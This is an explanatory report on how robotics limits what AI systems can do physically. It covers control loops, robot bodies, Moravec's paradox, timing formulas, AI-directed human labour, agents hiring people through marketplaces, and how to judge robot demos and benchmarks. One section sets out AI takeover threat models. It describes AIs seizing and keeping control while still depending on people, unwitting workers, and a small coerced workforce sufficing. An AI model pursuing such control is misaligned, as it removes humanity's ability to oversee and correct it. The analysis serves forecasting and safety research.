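# Robotics as a limit on what AI systems can do in the physical world

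## What an AI needs in order to act physically

Robotics is the branch of engineering that builds machines able to sense the physical world and act on it. Most AI systems are programs in data centres, so they need actuators to do physical work. In the narrow sense, an actuator is a device that turns energy into motion or force, such as the motor in a robot's joint. In a wider sense, it is any machine or person through which an AI changes the physical world. For example, an AI can design a pump and write out the steps for installing it, but a person or machine has to install it. AI systems can already plan a good deal of physical work that no robot can yet carry out, so predicting the effects of AI requires asking how long robotics will limit what AI can do, and in which jobs.

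The standards body ISO (2021) defines a robot as a programmed, actuated mechanism with some autonomy that performs locomotion, manipulation or positioning. Locomotion means moving the robot's own body, by legs, wheels, rotors or other means. Manipulation means grasping, moving, joining or reshaping objects. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Robotics* (2026) includes drones and self-driving cars in the category. VerWey's *Physical AI* (2026) notes that the International Federation of Robotics leaves both out of its definition and its counts of installed robots. The wider definition is more useful for judging what an AI can do physically, since a drone, for example, can deliver a parcel.

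### The control loop

A robot repeats a cycle in which sensors measure its surroundings and its own joints, a program works out the next movement, and motors carry it out. The program is called the policy and is now usually a trained neural network. How often the cycle has to repeat depends on what can go wrong between repetitions.

In an arm there are really several loops, one inside another. Zhang and Deng (2026), in *Neuro Inspired Robotics*, a survey that compares robots with the human nervous system, describe the usual arrangement. The policy issues a target position 5 to 50 times a second. Beneath it a joint controller, running up to 1,000 times a second, converts the target into turning force, or torque, and a still faster loop regulates the current in the motor. The joint controller follows a short rule:

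torque = k₁ × (target angle − actual angle) − k₂ × joint speed

The first term acts like a spring that pulls the joint towards its target, and the second like a damper that stops it from overshooting. Engineers usually fix the constants k₁ and k₂ in advance. Because torque grows with the error, an arm that runs into an obstacle pushes harder and harder, just as it would when deliberately pressing a part into place.

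Large neural networks are too slow to supply a new target 50 times a second, because one pass takes 50 to 300 milliseconds. Designers therefore use action chunks, in which the policy predicts the next half-second to two seconds of movement at once, and the robot executes one chunk while the model computes the next. New camera images don't affect a chunk that is already under way, so if a cup slides sideways, the arm keeps moving towards where the cup was. Human reflexes are much quicker. Zhang and Deng give about 30 milliseconds for the spinal reflex that corrects a disturbed limb and about 75 for the one that tightens a slipping grip.

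A legged robot needs its commands on time because gravity keeps acting on it between them, whereas an arm on a fixed base can stay still until a late command arrives. *Holosoma-Tracker* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) runs its policy 50 times a second, with faster joint controllers beneath it, on the Unitree G1, a humanoid (a robot of roughly human shape) that many laboratories use. *InterMimicGen* (2026) reports a rate of 500 times a second for the joint controllers on the same robot. The humanoid maker Figure describes a system with three layers in *Introducing Helix 02*. One network reasons slowly about goals, a second sets joint targets 200 times a second, and a third handles balance and contact 1,000 times a second.

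Large language models fall far short of any of these rates. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests at the AI company Anthropic, estimated that driving a legged robot's joints in real time takes about 83 commands a second and that language models managed 0.2 to 0.4, which is 200 to 400 times too slow. A language model can still direct a legged robot if a faster program does the balancing and the model only gives instructions such as "forward" or "turn left".

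### Degrees of freedom and types of body

The degrees of freedom of a machine are the smallest set of numbers needed to specify where every part of it is. A door has one, the angle of its hinge. A coin lying flat on a table has three, two for its position and one for its rotation. A rigid object in open space has six, so an arm needs at least six joints to bring its gripper to any position and angle within reach. The arm that Berman and colleagues used has seven, and the extra one lets the elbow move around an obstacle while the gripper stays still.

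The four-legged robot has 12 joints and the G1 has 29: six in each leg, three at the waist and seven in each arm. *InterMimicGen* uses a G1 with a pair of five-fingered hands, which add another 12 joints that motors drive directly. Each joint adds a number that the policy must get right at every step, and the joints affect one another. Legged robots are also harder to control because no motor acts directly on the position or tilt of the trunk. The robot can change these only by pushing on the ground with its feet.

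| Body | Motor-driven parts | Typical use | If new commands stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed arm | 6–7 joints | Handling objects within reach of one spot | Stays where it is |
| Wheeled robot with arms | Wheels plus the arm joints | Handling objects in several places on level floors | Stays upright |
| Quadruped | About 12 joints | Stairs, rough ground, inspection | Can stand on four feet, may fall in mid-stride |
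| Humanoid | 20–30 joints or more | Places built for people | Usually falls |
| Drone | Usually four or more rotors | Inspection and light loads by air | Drifts or falls, unless an onboard stabiliser takes over |

A robot's body affects how hard it is to control. In the *InterMimicGen* experiments, the humanoid needed a learned whole-body controller to stay upright, while a wheeled robot with arms did not. VerWey gives price ranges of $20,000 to $150,000 for an industrial arm, $15,000 to $80,000 for a wheeled mobile robot and $50,000 to $500,000 for a humanoid. The main argument for paying more for a humanoid is that people have built stairs, shelves and door handles to suit the human body. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review accepts this but adds that other robots do many of the same jobs better, such as repetitive assembly. Slow progress on humanoids therefore need not delay jobs that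 wheeled robots can do.

Combining locomotion with manipulation is harder than doing either alone. Lifting a box shifts the robot's balance, and taking a step changes what its hands can reach. Engineers have traditionally avoided the problem by having the robot walk, stop, steady itself and then reach, an approach Figure describes as slow and brittle.

### Autonomous, scripted and teleoperated robots

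ISO defines autonomy as the ability to perform intended tasks based on current state and sensing, without human intervention. Scripted and teleoperated robots can look the same as autonomous ones from the outside. A scripted robot repeats a motion that someone planned or recorded earlier. A person controls a teleoperated robot from a distance. Many surgical robots are teleoperated and use no AI.

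Cao and colleagues give an example of the first two. An operator wearing a consumer virtual-reality headset guided a G1 robot through picking up a bottle and setting it down on a target. The robot then replayed the recording and put the bottle on the target again, using a laser-based estimate of its own position and no information about where the bottle was. The tracking is impressive, but the replay works only if the bottle is where it stood before. The robotics company Figure makes a similar point about humanoids that jump and dance, saying that most of them replay motions planned beforehand and fail if an object shifts.

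### Moravec's paradox

A computer that plays excellent chess can still have trouble picking up the pieces. The best-known description of this problem is in the roboticist Hans Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children*, which says that computers reach adult level at checkers or intelligence tests fairly easily, but that it is difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. His *The Universal Robot* (1991) says that "in an absolute sense, reasoning is much easier than perceiving and acting". The evidence came from laboratories. In the early 1970s, when researchers attached cameras and arms to their reasoning programs, the best systems took hours to find and pick up a few blocks. By 1991, two desk-sized computers ranked among the world's top 100 chess players, but a person had to type in the moves.

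Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Animals have depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and large parts of the brain have become efficient at both. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and he argued that it seems hard only because people are not very good at it.

Moravec also offered an explanation based on computing power. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, Moravec (1976) estimated that the machines of the day were 100,000 to a million times too slow to match the nervous system at tasks like vision. In his 1991 essay, he estimated that matching a whole brain would take ten trillion operations a second. A single gaming graphics card now exceeds that, and robots still fumble, so a shortage of computing power cannot be the whole explanation.

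Researchers today more often blame a shortage of data. The Stanford review sets the roughly 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) behind a large language model against about a million episodes in the largest robot datasets, an episode being the record of one attempt at a task. The units differ, so the ratio means little, but nobody can download robot experience from the internet in the way they can download text. Zhang and Deng are not satisfied with this either. A seven-year-old has had seven years of experience in one body and still beats policies trained on more than a million recorded movements from dozens of robots, which they take as a sign that the design of the policies is at fault. (The child did start with a brain that evolution had shaped, so this partly leads back to Moravec.)

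It is less clear whether Moravec's paradox predicts anything. Lambert (2023), in *Can robotics take off like GenAI?*, pointed out that it rests on observation, not theory. Narayanan (2026), in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, argues that nobody has tested it. A proper test would rate how hard a broad sample of tasks is for people and for machines. Researchers pay little attention to tasks that are easy for both, like tic-tac-toe, or hard for both, like predicting stock prices, and the tasks that remain will fit the paradox whether or not it is true. Computer vision was a standard example of the paradox until deep learning suddenly improved object recognition around 2012. Narayanan concludes that calling robotics a "hard problem" gives false comfort about how soon it might change. That seems right. The paradox describes the field's progress so far fairly well, but it is a poor basis for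 predicting when robotics will advance.

### When robotics is the gating factor

A gating factor is something whose absence delays an outcome even when everything else needed for it is ready. One can test whether robotics is a gating factor by asking whether physical output would rise if the AI became more capable and the robots stayed the same. If it would, the AI is the limit, because the robots (or the people available to do the work) have capacity that the AI is failing to use. If it would not, the limit lies outside the AI. Robotics is then the obvious candidate, but one should also check that more or better robots would raise output, since the real obstacle might be a missing permit or a shortage of copper.

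"The robots stayed the same" has to mean the same machines in the same numbers, because software can change what a machine can do. Isola (2026), in *Robot-Use Agents*, imagines a language model controlling any robot with an internet connection, which would give existing robots new abilities without new sensors or motors. Isola concedes that long delays between commands remain and that dedicated systems still perform far better. But many machines could benefit. VerWey notes that Amazon alone reports a million robots in operation. Better AI raises the output of a warehouse arm that sits idle because its control policy fails on unfamiliar packages, since hardware was not the limit there. It does not help with a job that needs a finger joint no manufacturer has managed to build.

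Robotics covers both control and bodies, and one may be ready before the other. VerWey observes that batteries, motors, sensors and actuators improve far more slowly than software.

### A formula for the timing

For a stated task at a stated scale, the dates combine like this:

T(robots) = max(T(control), T(body)) + supply delay

T(physical) = min(T(people), T(robots))

T(control) is the date when some policy can do the task reliably enough, given a suitable machine. T(body) is the date when a suitable machine exists. A robot needs both, so the formula takes the later date and adds the time it takes to build and install enough units. T(people) is the date when people can do the work at that scale by following the AI's detailed instructions. The AI can use either robots or people, so physical work begins when the first of them is ready.

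As an example with invented dates, suppose data centres need 50,000 failed parts replaced each day. If control is ready in 2028, a good enough hand exists in 2030, and building the robots then takes two years, T(robots) is 2032. But if enough technicians are available in 2027, T(physical) is 2027, and robotics does not delay the start of the work.

If the task instead requires five million replacements a day, training enough technicians takes until 2036. The robotic hand arrives in 2030 and building the larger fleet takes four years, so T(robots) is 2034. This is sooner than the technicians would be ready, so T(physical) is also 2034. At this scale, robotics is the limit. An AI breakthrough that made control ready in 2027 would not change the date, because the hand would still arrive in 2030. If the hand arrived in 2028, physical action could start in 2032. If it arrived in 2027, the start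 would still be 2032, because control is not ready until 2028.

The formula simplifies reality in a few ways. Manufacturers can build factories before the software is finished, which shortens the supply delay. A better body can also make control easier. Zhang and Deng describe a springy wrist that guides a peg into a hole by contact forces alone, with no sensing or computation. And if the outcome in question is AI that runs its own machinery without human work, T(people) drops out, leaving only T(robots).

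The dates also differ widely between tasks. Moravec could list spot welding, spray painting and electronics assembly as profitable robot jobs in 1991, so T(robots) for those tasks is decades in the past, at least at the scale of a car plant. VerWey reports that industrial robots well suited to boxes and car parts still "fail spectacularly" on the soft, stretchy materials of textile manufacturing. Anyone who forecasts a year for the arrival of robotics therefore has to specify the task and the number of robots.

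## Working out which physical jobs need a robot

The first step in forecasting how long robotics will hold an AI back is to list the physical tasks that the AI's goal requires, each small enough for one worker or one machine. The next is to identify who or what could do each task today. Many of the tasks don't need a general-purpose robot, meaning one that can switch between unrelated jobs as a person can.

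### Three substitutes for a general-purpose robot

People following instructions are the most flexible substitute for a robot. Someone with a phone can travel to a site, open the door, use ordinary tools and notice a burning smell. But people need wages and sleep, some jobs take them years to learn, and they can refuse.

Specialised machines do one job faster or more cheaply than a person, but they usually leave some small related tasks for people to do. Waymo's driverless taxis carry passengers around several American cities, but a taxi can't move off if a passenger leaves the door ajar. Euronews (2026) describes a pilot scheme in Atlanta that alerts nearby delivery drivers to go and shut the door, and Fortune (2026) reports payments of up to $24 for doing so. Waymo expects later vehicles to have automated doors. This small change to the taxi would remove the need for a person without requiring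 a separate robot to shut the door.

The cheapest substitute for a robot is existing equipment that takes digital commands, such as a machine tool, a laboratory instrument or the valves in a power station. An AI needs only access to the equipment and the skill to run it. Such equipment rarely loads or repairs itself, so people usually have to do that work. For example, software can run a lathe while a person brings the metal and clears the jams.

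### How much work is physical

The research group Epoch AI used a language model to sort the tasks in O*NET, a database of American occupations, by whether a person could do them entirely from home with a computer. About 34% of the tasks qualified, but only 13% of occupations had all five of their most important tasks qualify. The economists Dingel and Neiman had earlier estimated that 37% of US jobs, accounting for 46% of wages, could be done from home. The Federal Reserve's *The Ability to Work Remotely* (2021) estimates that 42% of workers were in occupations that needed no physical presence in February 2020.

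Robotics and Automation News (2025) reports that the consultancy McKinsey Global Institute counts about two-thirds of US work hours as non-physical. That leaves about a third that need a capable body, whereas on Epoch's count up to two-thirds of tasks might need one. Much of the gap probably arises because Epoch asks whether work can be done remotely, while McKinsey asks whether it is physical. A receptionist has to be in the building, so the job isn't remote, but most of it takes no strength or dexterity, and a screen with a loudspeaker could do some of it. McKinsey's question is therefore more useful for judging how much work needs a robot.

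Epoch also modelled what would happen to the US economy if AI did all the remote work. The answer depends on the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily one kind of work can replace another. In the pessimistic case, with an elasticity of 0.5, output roughly doubles and then stops. The ceiling is easy to check. With unlimited remote work, this model gives

output = in-person labour ÷ 0.66

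where today's output and labour both count as 1. If half the displaced remote workers take in-person jobs, in-person labour rises from 66 to 83 workers in every hundred, a factor of 1.26, and 1.26 ÷ 0.66 is about 1.9. In the optimistic case, with an elasticity of 10, output grows more than tenfold. Epoch's analysis favours that case, partly because US output fell only about 9% in early 2020 while roughly a third of workers moved home. This is weak evidence for the point at issue. The pandemic showed that office workers can do office work at home, which is a long way from showing that more office work can stand in for plumbing.

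### AI-directed human labour

The ceiling rises if AI also makes the people doing physical work more productive. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note on how fast physical production could grow, calls this AI-directed human labour. The note predicts this will come before fully automated factories because it requires advances only in AI's cognitive abilities. Workers would wear cameras and microphones, perhaps just the ones in their phones. The AI would advise each worker in real time, use the recordings to improve methods across the factory, and coordinate many people on one project, changing the plan as they worked.

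Forethought estimates that this could raise physical output about tenfold, by multiplying three factors:

2 (better workers) × 3 (better-run organisations) × 2 (more manual workers) = 12, rounded down to about 10

The factor for better workers comes from studies of output within single firms, where the best workers produce 1.5 to 2 times the average. For the factor to reach 2, AI advice would have to raise the average worker's output to the top of that range. Some of the gap between average and best workers must come from strength, stamina and practised manual skill, which advice through an earpiece can't supply. Forethought replies that AI might make workers better than today's best, who may not be near the physical limit themselves.

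The 3 is the ratio between top firms and average ones. Using it leads to double counting, because top firms presumably hire better workers, whom the estimate already includes. They presumably also own better machines, which advice alone doesn't provide.

Forethought gives no calculation for its estimate of a doubling in manual workers. If all the remote workers in Epoch's 34% switched to in-person work, the in-person workforce would grow from 66% to 100% of workers, a factor of 1.5. The Federal Reserve's figure of 42% gives a factor of 1.7. If only half of Epoch's remote workers switched, the factor would be about 1.3. McKinsey's split of work hours fits the estimate better, because moving half of all non-physical hours into physical work would nearly double the physical hours. Some of those hours could move without anyone changing jobs. For example, a nurse could spend more time with patients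 if an AI took over the paperwork.

| Factor | Forethought's figure | A more cautious figure | Reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | 2 | 1 | Already inside the gap between firms |
| Better-run organisations | 3 | 3 | Left unchanged |
| More manual workers | 2 | 1.3 | Half of remote workers switch |
| Product | 12, given as about 10 | About 4 | |

Even 4 may be too high in the short run, because a bakery that hires more bakers but keeps the same ovens soon runs out of oven space. Forethought labels the note as rough. Still, a fourfold rise in physical output would be enormous, and it would not require better robots. An AI whose plans required a smaller increase would be limited by people's willingness, regulation and the time it takes to reorganise work.

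### AI agents that hire people

AI agents began hiring people for errands in 2026, on a small scale. The best-known marketplace, RentAHuman, opened in February so that agents could post paid tasks for people. Semafor reported that an agent helping to run a convention noticed the beer was running low and paid a person to deliver more. By December, RentAHuman advertised more than 787,000 profiles of people for hire.

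Demand from agents is much smaller than that supply. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) examined 779 task listings from the end of May. Going by their labels, which nobody can verify, people had posted 676 and agents or bots had posted 72. The 72 came from 20 displayed names. Of all the listings, 48.5% involved physical action, and the requesters had already cancelled more than half. Of two rival sites, one had a single listing and the other had none. RentAHuman's founder said in *Hire a human* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) that most listings still come from people who run or use agents. One of these was from a Hungarian artist, who paid someone $70 to stand in a Budapest square for two hours with a sign reading "An AI hired me for this job."

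An agent that hires a stranger also needs to check the work. It can't see for itself whether the job is finished, so it asks for evidence. YeckehZaare found that requesters asked for photographs in 37% of listings and proof of identity in 31%. They asked for physical action, proof of location or repeated checks in 75% of listings with an agent label and 55% of those with a human label, though with so few requesters the difference could be chance.

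Employing people for longer is a harder test of an AI's ability to direct them. Andon Labs is a startup that lets AI agents run small businesses. Its agent Luna manages a shop in San Francisco and hired two full-time workers, though Fortune (2026) notes that Andon Labs is their legal employer and guarantees their pay. Luna dismissed one of its staff who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, and *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had forgotten the attendance policy it had written. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) describes how the agent managing the company's café there ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove. The agent then suggested using the high-speed oven, and the staff had to explain that the eggs would probably explode.

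So an AI can already recruit people, pay them and give them instructions. It lacks memory and local knowledge, and in Stockholm the baristas supplied the local knowledge. The tenfold estimate assumes that knowledge flows mostly from the AI to the workers.

### Self-sufficient AI and its weaker versions

Human labour directed by AI doesn't count if the question is when AI could do without people altogether. *Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) defines a self-sufficient AI population as a set of AI systems, together with the chips, power plants, factories and robots they depend on, that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. Ajeya Cotra is a researcher at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

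The definition covers two kinds of physical work. To avoid shutting down, the AIs would have to repair and eventually replace the power supply and the buildings that house their chips. To grow, they could at first make their code more efficient and fit more copies on the same hardware. Once those gains ran out, they would have to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build new data centres and power sources. The definition requires more than the ability to do this work, because if people still maintained the power plants on the day they died, AIs capable of running the plants through robots might not build those robots before the grid failed.

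In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has long covered self-driving cars and delivery robots, debate the title question. Cotra thinks AI will more likely than not stop needing humans within ten years, while Lee's median estimate is fifty. Cotra also proposes weaker milestones, which she expects to matter more for policy. These are based on how many people an AI population of a given size still needs, and whether they must be experts or can be anyone the AI directs. In her example, an AI population depends on a thousand unskilled people wearing head-mounted cameras and earpieces.

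Lee agrees that something of this kind could come a decade or more before full self-sufficiency, if people would put up with it, but he thinks it would take tens of millions of people because the leftover work is scattered. Somebody has to go down the mine, climb the pole to replace a fibre-optic cable, or wriggle through a crawl space to connect one. A robot might do 99% of a job, but if the other 1% is at a mine in Chile, a person has to be at that mine. Cotra imagines thousands of people working beside millions of robots, like the few workers in a nearly automated factory who still pick things up and put them down. Lee doesn't find that plausible either, though he is unsure whether the true figure is millions or hundreds of millions.

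Cotra guesses that today's AI population depends on tens of millions of people. If the number is 20 million, and automation takes over 95% to 99% of their work and then stalls, as Lee expects, an AI population of the same size would still need between 200,000 and a million people. Getting down to 2,000 would require machines to do 99.99% of the work. On these numbers, the dispute is mostly about the last 1%. At that stage the number of sites matters more than the number of hours, because a person needed for ten minutes a week in Chile can't spend the rest of the week working in Taiwan. Lee's estimate of tens of millions looks too high for an AI population no larger than today's, unless each site needs far more cover than its hours of work suggest. Cotra's estimate of thousands depends on robots that can also handle the odd jobs.

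### Tacit knowledge

Lee's other argument is about tacit knowledge, which people have from experience and have never written down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, even with the machines and textbooks left behind. Lee's reason is that thousands of people in Taiwan each know something very specific, such as which settings stop a certain fault on a certain machine.

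Cotra has two replies. The first is that automating those workers' jobs would be profitable, so companies will have trained AI systems to do them well before the people are gone. The second is that a sufficiently intelligent system could work out the answers itself by reading the textbooks, doing the job badly at first and experimenting. The moderator, Clara Collier, pointed out that the first reply is stronger for chip factories than for the thousands of suppliers behind them, since nobody has much to gain from automating the production of an obscure component. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to cover those suppliers, much as language models learned many kinds of writing at once. As for the second reply, trial and error on a production line takes weeks and uses up wafers, however intelligent the system is.

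### Why the number matters for an AI takeover

Cotra studies whether AI systems could seize control of the world, and the number of people they need directly affects one way this could happen. AIs that killed everyone before becoming self-sufficient would eventually stop functioning too. While they depend on tens of millions of workers, they need a large part of humanity to keep working. Once they need only thousands or hundreds, a small group of coerced or willing people might be enough.

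A high number offers less protection than it seems to. Cotra thinks AIs could plausibly take control and keep it while still relying on people for important physical work, as human rulers do. The workers don't need to know what they are helping with. Pérez Colomé describes a RentAHuman listing that offered €9 for walking slowly in circles outside Porto's city hall for ten minutes and filming it. Somebody did it, even though the listing gave no reason for the task.

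### Three cases

Suppose an AI system is testing whether a new compound slows the growth of a bacterium. Someone has to thaw the bacteria, pipette them into a plate with the compound, put the plate in an incubator and measure the growth every hour. Software can already run the measuring instrument, a specialised machine can do the pipetting, and a technician can do everything else in an afternoon. T(people) is in the past, so robotics doesn't delay this experiment. Running a million such experiments a week would need more automation, but even then purpose-built machines that move plates along a track might do better than robots with hands.

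A chip factory is a harder case because the answer depends on the goal. Keeping an existing factory going requires no new robots, because it already has staff. Lee supposes that machines already do most of the routine work and that people are there largely for repairs. Building many more factories would require many more people who can do those repairs, and they are scarce. An AI with the experts' knowledge could talk newcomers through the work, and output would rise without any change in the robots. So by the test for a gating factor, the limit is knowledge. Robotics becomes the limit only if the factory has to run without people, or if finding and training them takes too long.

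Sustaining the whole supply chain without people reverses the logic of the experiment. T(people) drops out, and every indispensable task has to be ready:

T(self-sufficient) = the latest T(robots) among all the tasks that nothing can replace

If robots could do 999 of a thousand such tasks by 2035 and the last one by 2050, the date would be 2050. The AIs could bring that date forward by stockpiling a part, redesigning equipment to work without it, or changing the equipment to suit the robots they had. Lee suggests that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could manage most tasks if somebody rebuilt the world's machines with bigger knobs.

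## How to read a robot demonstration or test score

Estimating T(robots) for a task requires knowing how well robots can do it now. Most of the evidence comes from company videos and test scores, and both can mislead. A robot that folds a shirt on camera might succeed half the time or 999 times in a thousand.

### Seven checks

1. Was the robot autonomous? Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, a review of robot capabilities for Epoch AI, judged that a household robot from the company 1X was apparently not autonomous when it watered plants on video. Teleoperated footage is still useful evidence about hardware. If a person can do the job through the robot, the body is good enough and only the control is missing.

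2. Did anyone cut the video or speed it up? Cuts can hide failed attempts and people putting objects back. Figure's hour-long video of a humanoid sorting packages has no cuts, which makes it better evidence than a string of short clips. The startup SkildAI sped up its video of a robot putting earphones in their case by varying amounts, so Rivière and Denain could only estimate that the robot was at least three times slower than a person.

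3. How many trials did the testers run? One success proves only that the task is possible. Many studies of real robots run just 10 to 20 trials per task, according to *The Evaluation Bottleneck of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026). This is a survey of 582 papers on vision-language-action models (VLAs), which are policies that take camera images and an instruction and output robot movements.

4. What counted as success? Some tests give partial credit. A robot that puts away four dishes out of five might score 80% on one test and zero on another. In this report, "success rate" means the share of trials in which the robot completed the whole task.

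5. How often did people intervene, meaning help or correct the robot? A robot from DYNA Robotics folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours with a 99.4% success rate and no interventions. About five napkins came out badly, but nobody had to step in. Loki Robotics ran cleaning robots in eight-hour shifts for more than six months, but many unusual situations needed a teleoperator. At the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing, as Tao (2026) reports in *Robots make beds, shelve books as China's robot games leave stadium*, a single intervention during the household event made the whole run count as remote control, at half weight.

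6. How fast was it? Rivière and Denain found that robots are typically 3 to 10 times slower than people. A robot working 20 hours a day at a third of human speed does nearly seven hours of human work, which may be plenty. At a tenth of human speed it does two. Some jobs, such as frying an egg, don't allow for slowness at all.

7. Were the objects, rooms and tasks new to it? Success with things that were not in the training data is called transfer. Rivière and Denain advise assuming that a robot can't do this unless someone has shown it.

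### The arithmetic of reliability

Long tasks are much harder than short ones because errors accumulate. If a task has ten steps and the robot succeeds at each 95% of the time, it completes all ten about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). With 100 steps at 99% each, it completes the whole task about 37% of the time.

This assumes that one failed step ruins the task. Suppose the robot notices each failure and gets one more try. Its success rate per step rises to 1 − 0.05² = 99.75%, and it completes ten steps about 98% of the time. Halving the error rate without retries would give only 78%. A robot that recovers from mistakes can therefore be far more useful than one that makes slightly fewer, provided the mistakes can be undone, such as dropping a sock rather than an egg.

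Small numbers of trials leave a lot of uncertainty. Suppose a robot succeeds in 19 trials out of 20. A standard formula, the Wilson interval, gives the range of true success rates that fit such a result:

range = [p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate (0.95), n is the number of trials (20), and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The range is about 76% to 99%, so the robot could fail anywhere from one time in four to one time in a hundred. For the napkin run, with about 850 trials, the range is 98.6% to 99.7%. Only 16.7% of the papers reviewed in *The Evaluation Bottleneck of Vision-Language-Action Models* report confidence intervals or anything comparable.

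It takes many trials without a failure to show that a robot's failure rate is low. A robot that fails 1% of the time still has a 5% chance of getting through 299 trials without a failure, since 0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.05. So it takes about 300 flawless trials to support a claim that the failure rate is below 1%, and about 3,000 for 0.1%. The trials also have to resemble the job, because 300 successes with the same mug are weak evidence that the robot can handle other mugs.

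The practical effect of a failure rate depends on how often the robot acts. The table uses an assumed rate of 60 operations an hour and an invented figure of five minutes of a person's time to sort out each failure.

| Success per operation | Average time between failures | Failures in eight hours | Robots one attendant could cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 20 minutes | 24 | 4 |
| 99% | 100 minutes | About 5 | 20 |
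| 99.9% | Nearly 17 hours | About 0.5 | 200 |

The last column is a maximum, since two robots may fail at once. Going from 99% to 99.9% cuts the human labour needed by a factor of ten. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that warehouse picking robots exceed 99% and may reach 99.9%.

### Epoch AI's five levels

Rivière and Denain sort tasks into five levels, judging each task by whichever robot does it best.

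| Level | What robots have shown |
|---|---|
| Early research stage | Fragments of the task, with core abilities unproven even in controlled settings |
| Significant limits in lab | Individual skills, under severe constraints |
| Validated in lab | Most of the abilities required, with reasonable reliability in controlled settings |
| Pilot deployment | Real work, in a few places or with a limited range of operations |
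| Production deployment | Commercial work that has proven economic value and meets the field's safety and quality standards |

The first two levels differ mostly in how much of the task robots have attempted. Robots have done every part of watering a plant, though they spill water and pour it on the leaves, so watering is at the second level. Furniture assembly is at the first level because no robot has shown that it can handle the tools and the variety of parts.

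A task's level also depends on how strictly one defines it. Rivière and Denain's cooking task requires a robot to learn new recipes from fewer than ten demonstrations, which is partly why cooking ranks at the bottom. Making one kind of sandwich would probably rank higher. The top two levels measure commercial success as well as ability. Regulation might keep a capable robot in a pilot, while a less capable one might reach production because people step in when it fails. Amazon's Vulcan, a warehouse arm at the top level, calls for a person when it can't handle an item.

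### Why simulated tests and real robots disagree

In a simulated test, software models the robot, its surroundings and the physics, and the policy controls the simulated robot. These tests are cheap, nobody has to reset the objects by hand after each trial, and every policy can face exactly the same conditions.

X Square Robot, a company that built its own simulated test, explains in its *X2Real Technical Report* (2026) why such tests often mislead. Simulated objects look and move differently from real ones, and simulated motors respond differently, so a policy may score well by exploiting quirks of the simulator. Many tests also cover only a few pick-and-place tasks with a fixed set of objects. Because a simulation is repeatable, a team can tune its policy to the test, in extreme cases until the policy has memorised particular scenes.

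X Square adjusted its simulated arms until they followed the same path as the real ones to within millimetres. For a policy trained only on real data, simulated and real scores then had a correlation of 0.84, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. That is a strong result, but correlation measures only how closely the scores rise and fall together. If a simulator added 20 points to every real score, the correlation would be perfect even though every simulated score was wrong. The company also tested four policies under unfamiliar conditions, and the best policy's score fell from 53.9% to 34.3%.

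*The Evaluation Bottleneck of Vision-Language-Action Models* concludes that a simulator predicts real performance only for the kinds of robot, task and camera that someone has checked it against. SimplerEnv, a simulator modelled on two real robot setups, predicted results well on those setups. But it can't test policies that use wrist cameras, and it failed to predict how newer general-purpose policies would perform.

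Popular tests such as LIBERO have no such calibration. Several recent models score above 98% on LIBERO, where a lead of a point or two could easily be chance. Strong recent models score only about 40% to 55% on RoboCasa, another simulated test, which has more complex scenes and tasks. A reader who saw only the LIBERO scores might think robots had nearly mastered handling objects.

Scores from real robots are hard to compare across laboratories because each laboratory chooses its own robots, objects and definition of success. One laboratory's 80% may be a worse result than another's 60%. A controlled simulation can be a better way to compare two policies. Shared tests on real robots help, but people can game them too. In RoboArena, volunteers compare pairs of policies, and *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* reports that some teams often left their assigned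 comparisons unfinished, which could bias the ranking.

### The Humanoid Olympics

In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson set 15 household challenges in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*, with a bronze, silver and gold task in each of five events. He chose tasks that required abilities robots seemed to lack at the time, such as a sense of touch and fine control of the fingers. Each entry had to be an uncut video, at normal speed, of an autonomous robot completing the task in no more than ten times Holson's own time. The first robot to succeed at each task won its medal.

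Those rules cover autonomy, editing and speed, but they don't require reliability. A robot that succeeds one time in ten has a 65% chance of at least one success in ten attempts (1 − 0.9¹⁰), and the team needs to submit only one successful attempt.

Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it* reports that the robotics company Physical Intelligence had completed 11 of the 15 challenges within about three months. The company's own account, *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025), describes ten, plus an orange that the robot peeled with a tool. The rules forbade tools and the company doesn't count the orange, so the orange is probably the eleventh in Scientific American's count. The company also changed the key task. Holson had wanted someone to drop the keys into the robot's hand, but the robot picked its key up from a table. *Benjie's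 Humanoid Olympics*, Holson's post setting a second round of challenges, lists a one-handed version of the key task as still unclaimed.

On average, the robots succeeded in 52% of attempts and got 72% of the way through the tasks. At a 52% success rate, a robot would succeed three times in a row only about 14% of the time. Rivière and Denain, who cite the 52% in their review, also estimate that a robot opening locks with a key was about five times slower than a person, and they saw no sign that it could open other locks. It turned the key the right way round without looking at the keyhole, which suggests that it had learned those particular locks. Holson told Scientific American that a different table, different lighting or a different sock might make a robot fail.

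So these robots were a long way from being useful in a home, but the result is still impressive evidence of how quickly robots can learn. Physical Intelligence started with a model it already had and collected less than nine hours of new data for most tasks. A model with no earlier training on robot data completed none of the tasks when Physical Intelligence tried the same approach. Holson had expected the hardest challenges to take a year or more, and he had thought that spreading peanut butter and turning a key would need force sensors. The robots managed with cameras alone. One of the gold tasks they missed, hanging up a dress shirt, was impossible because the gripper was too wide for the sleeve.

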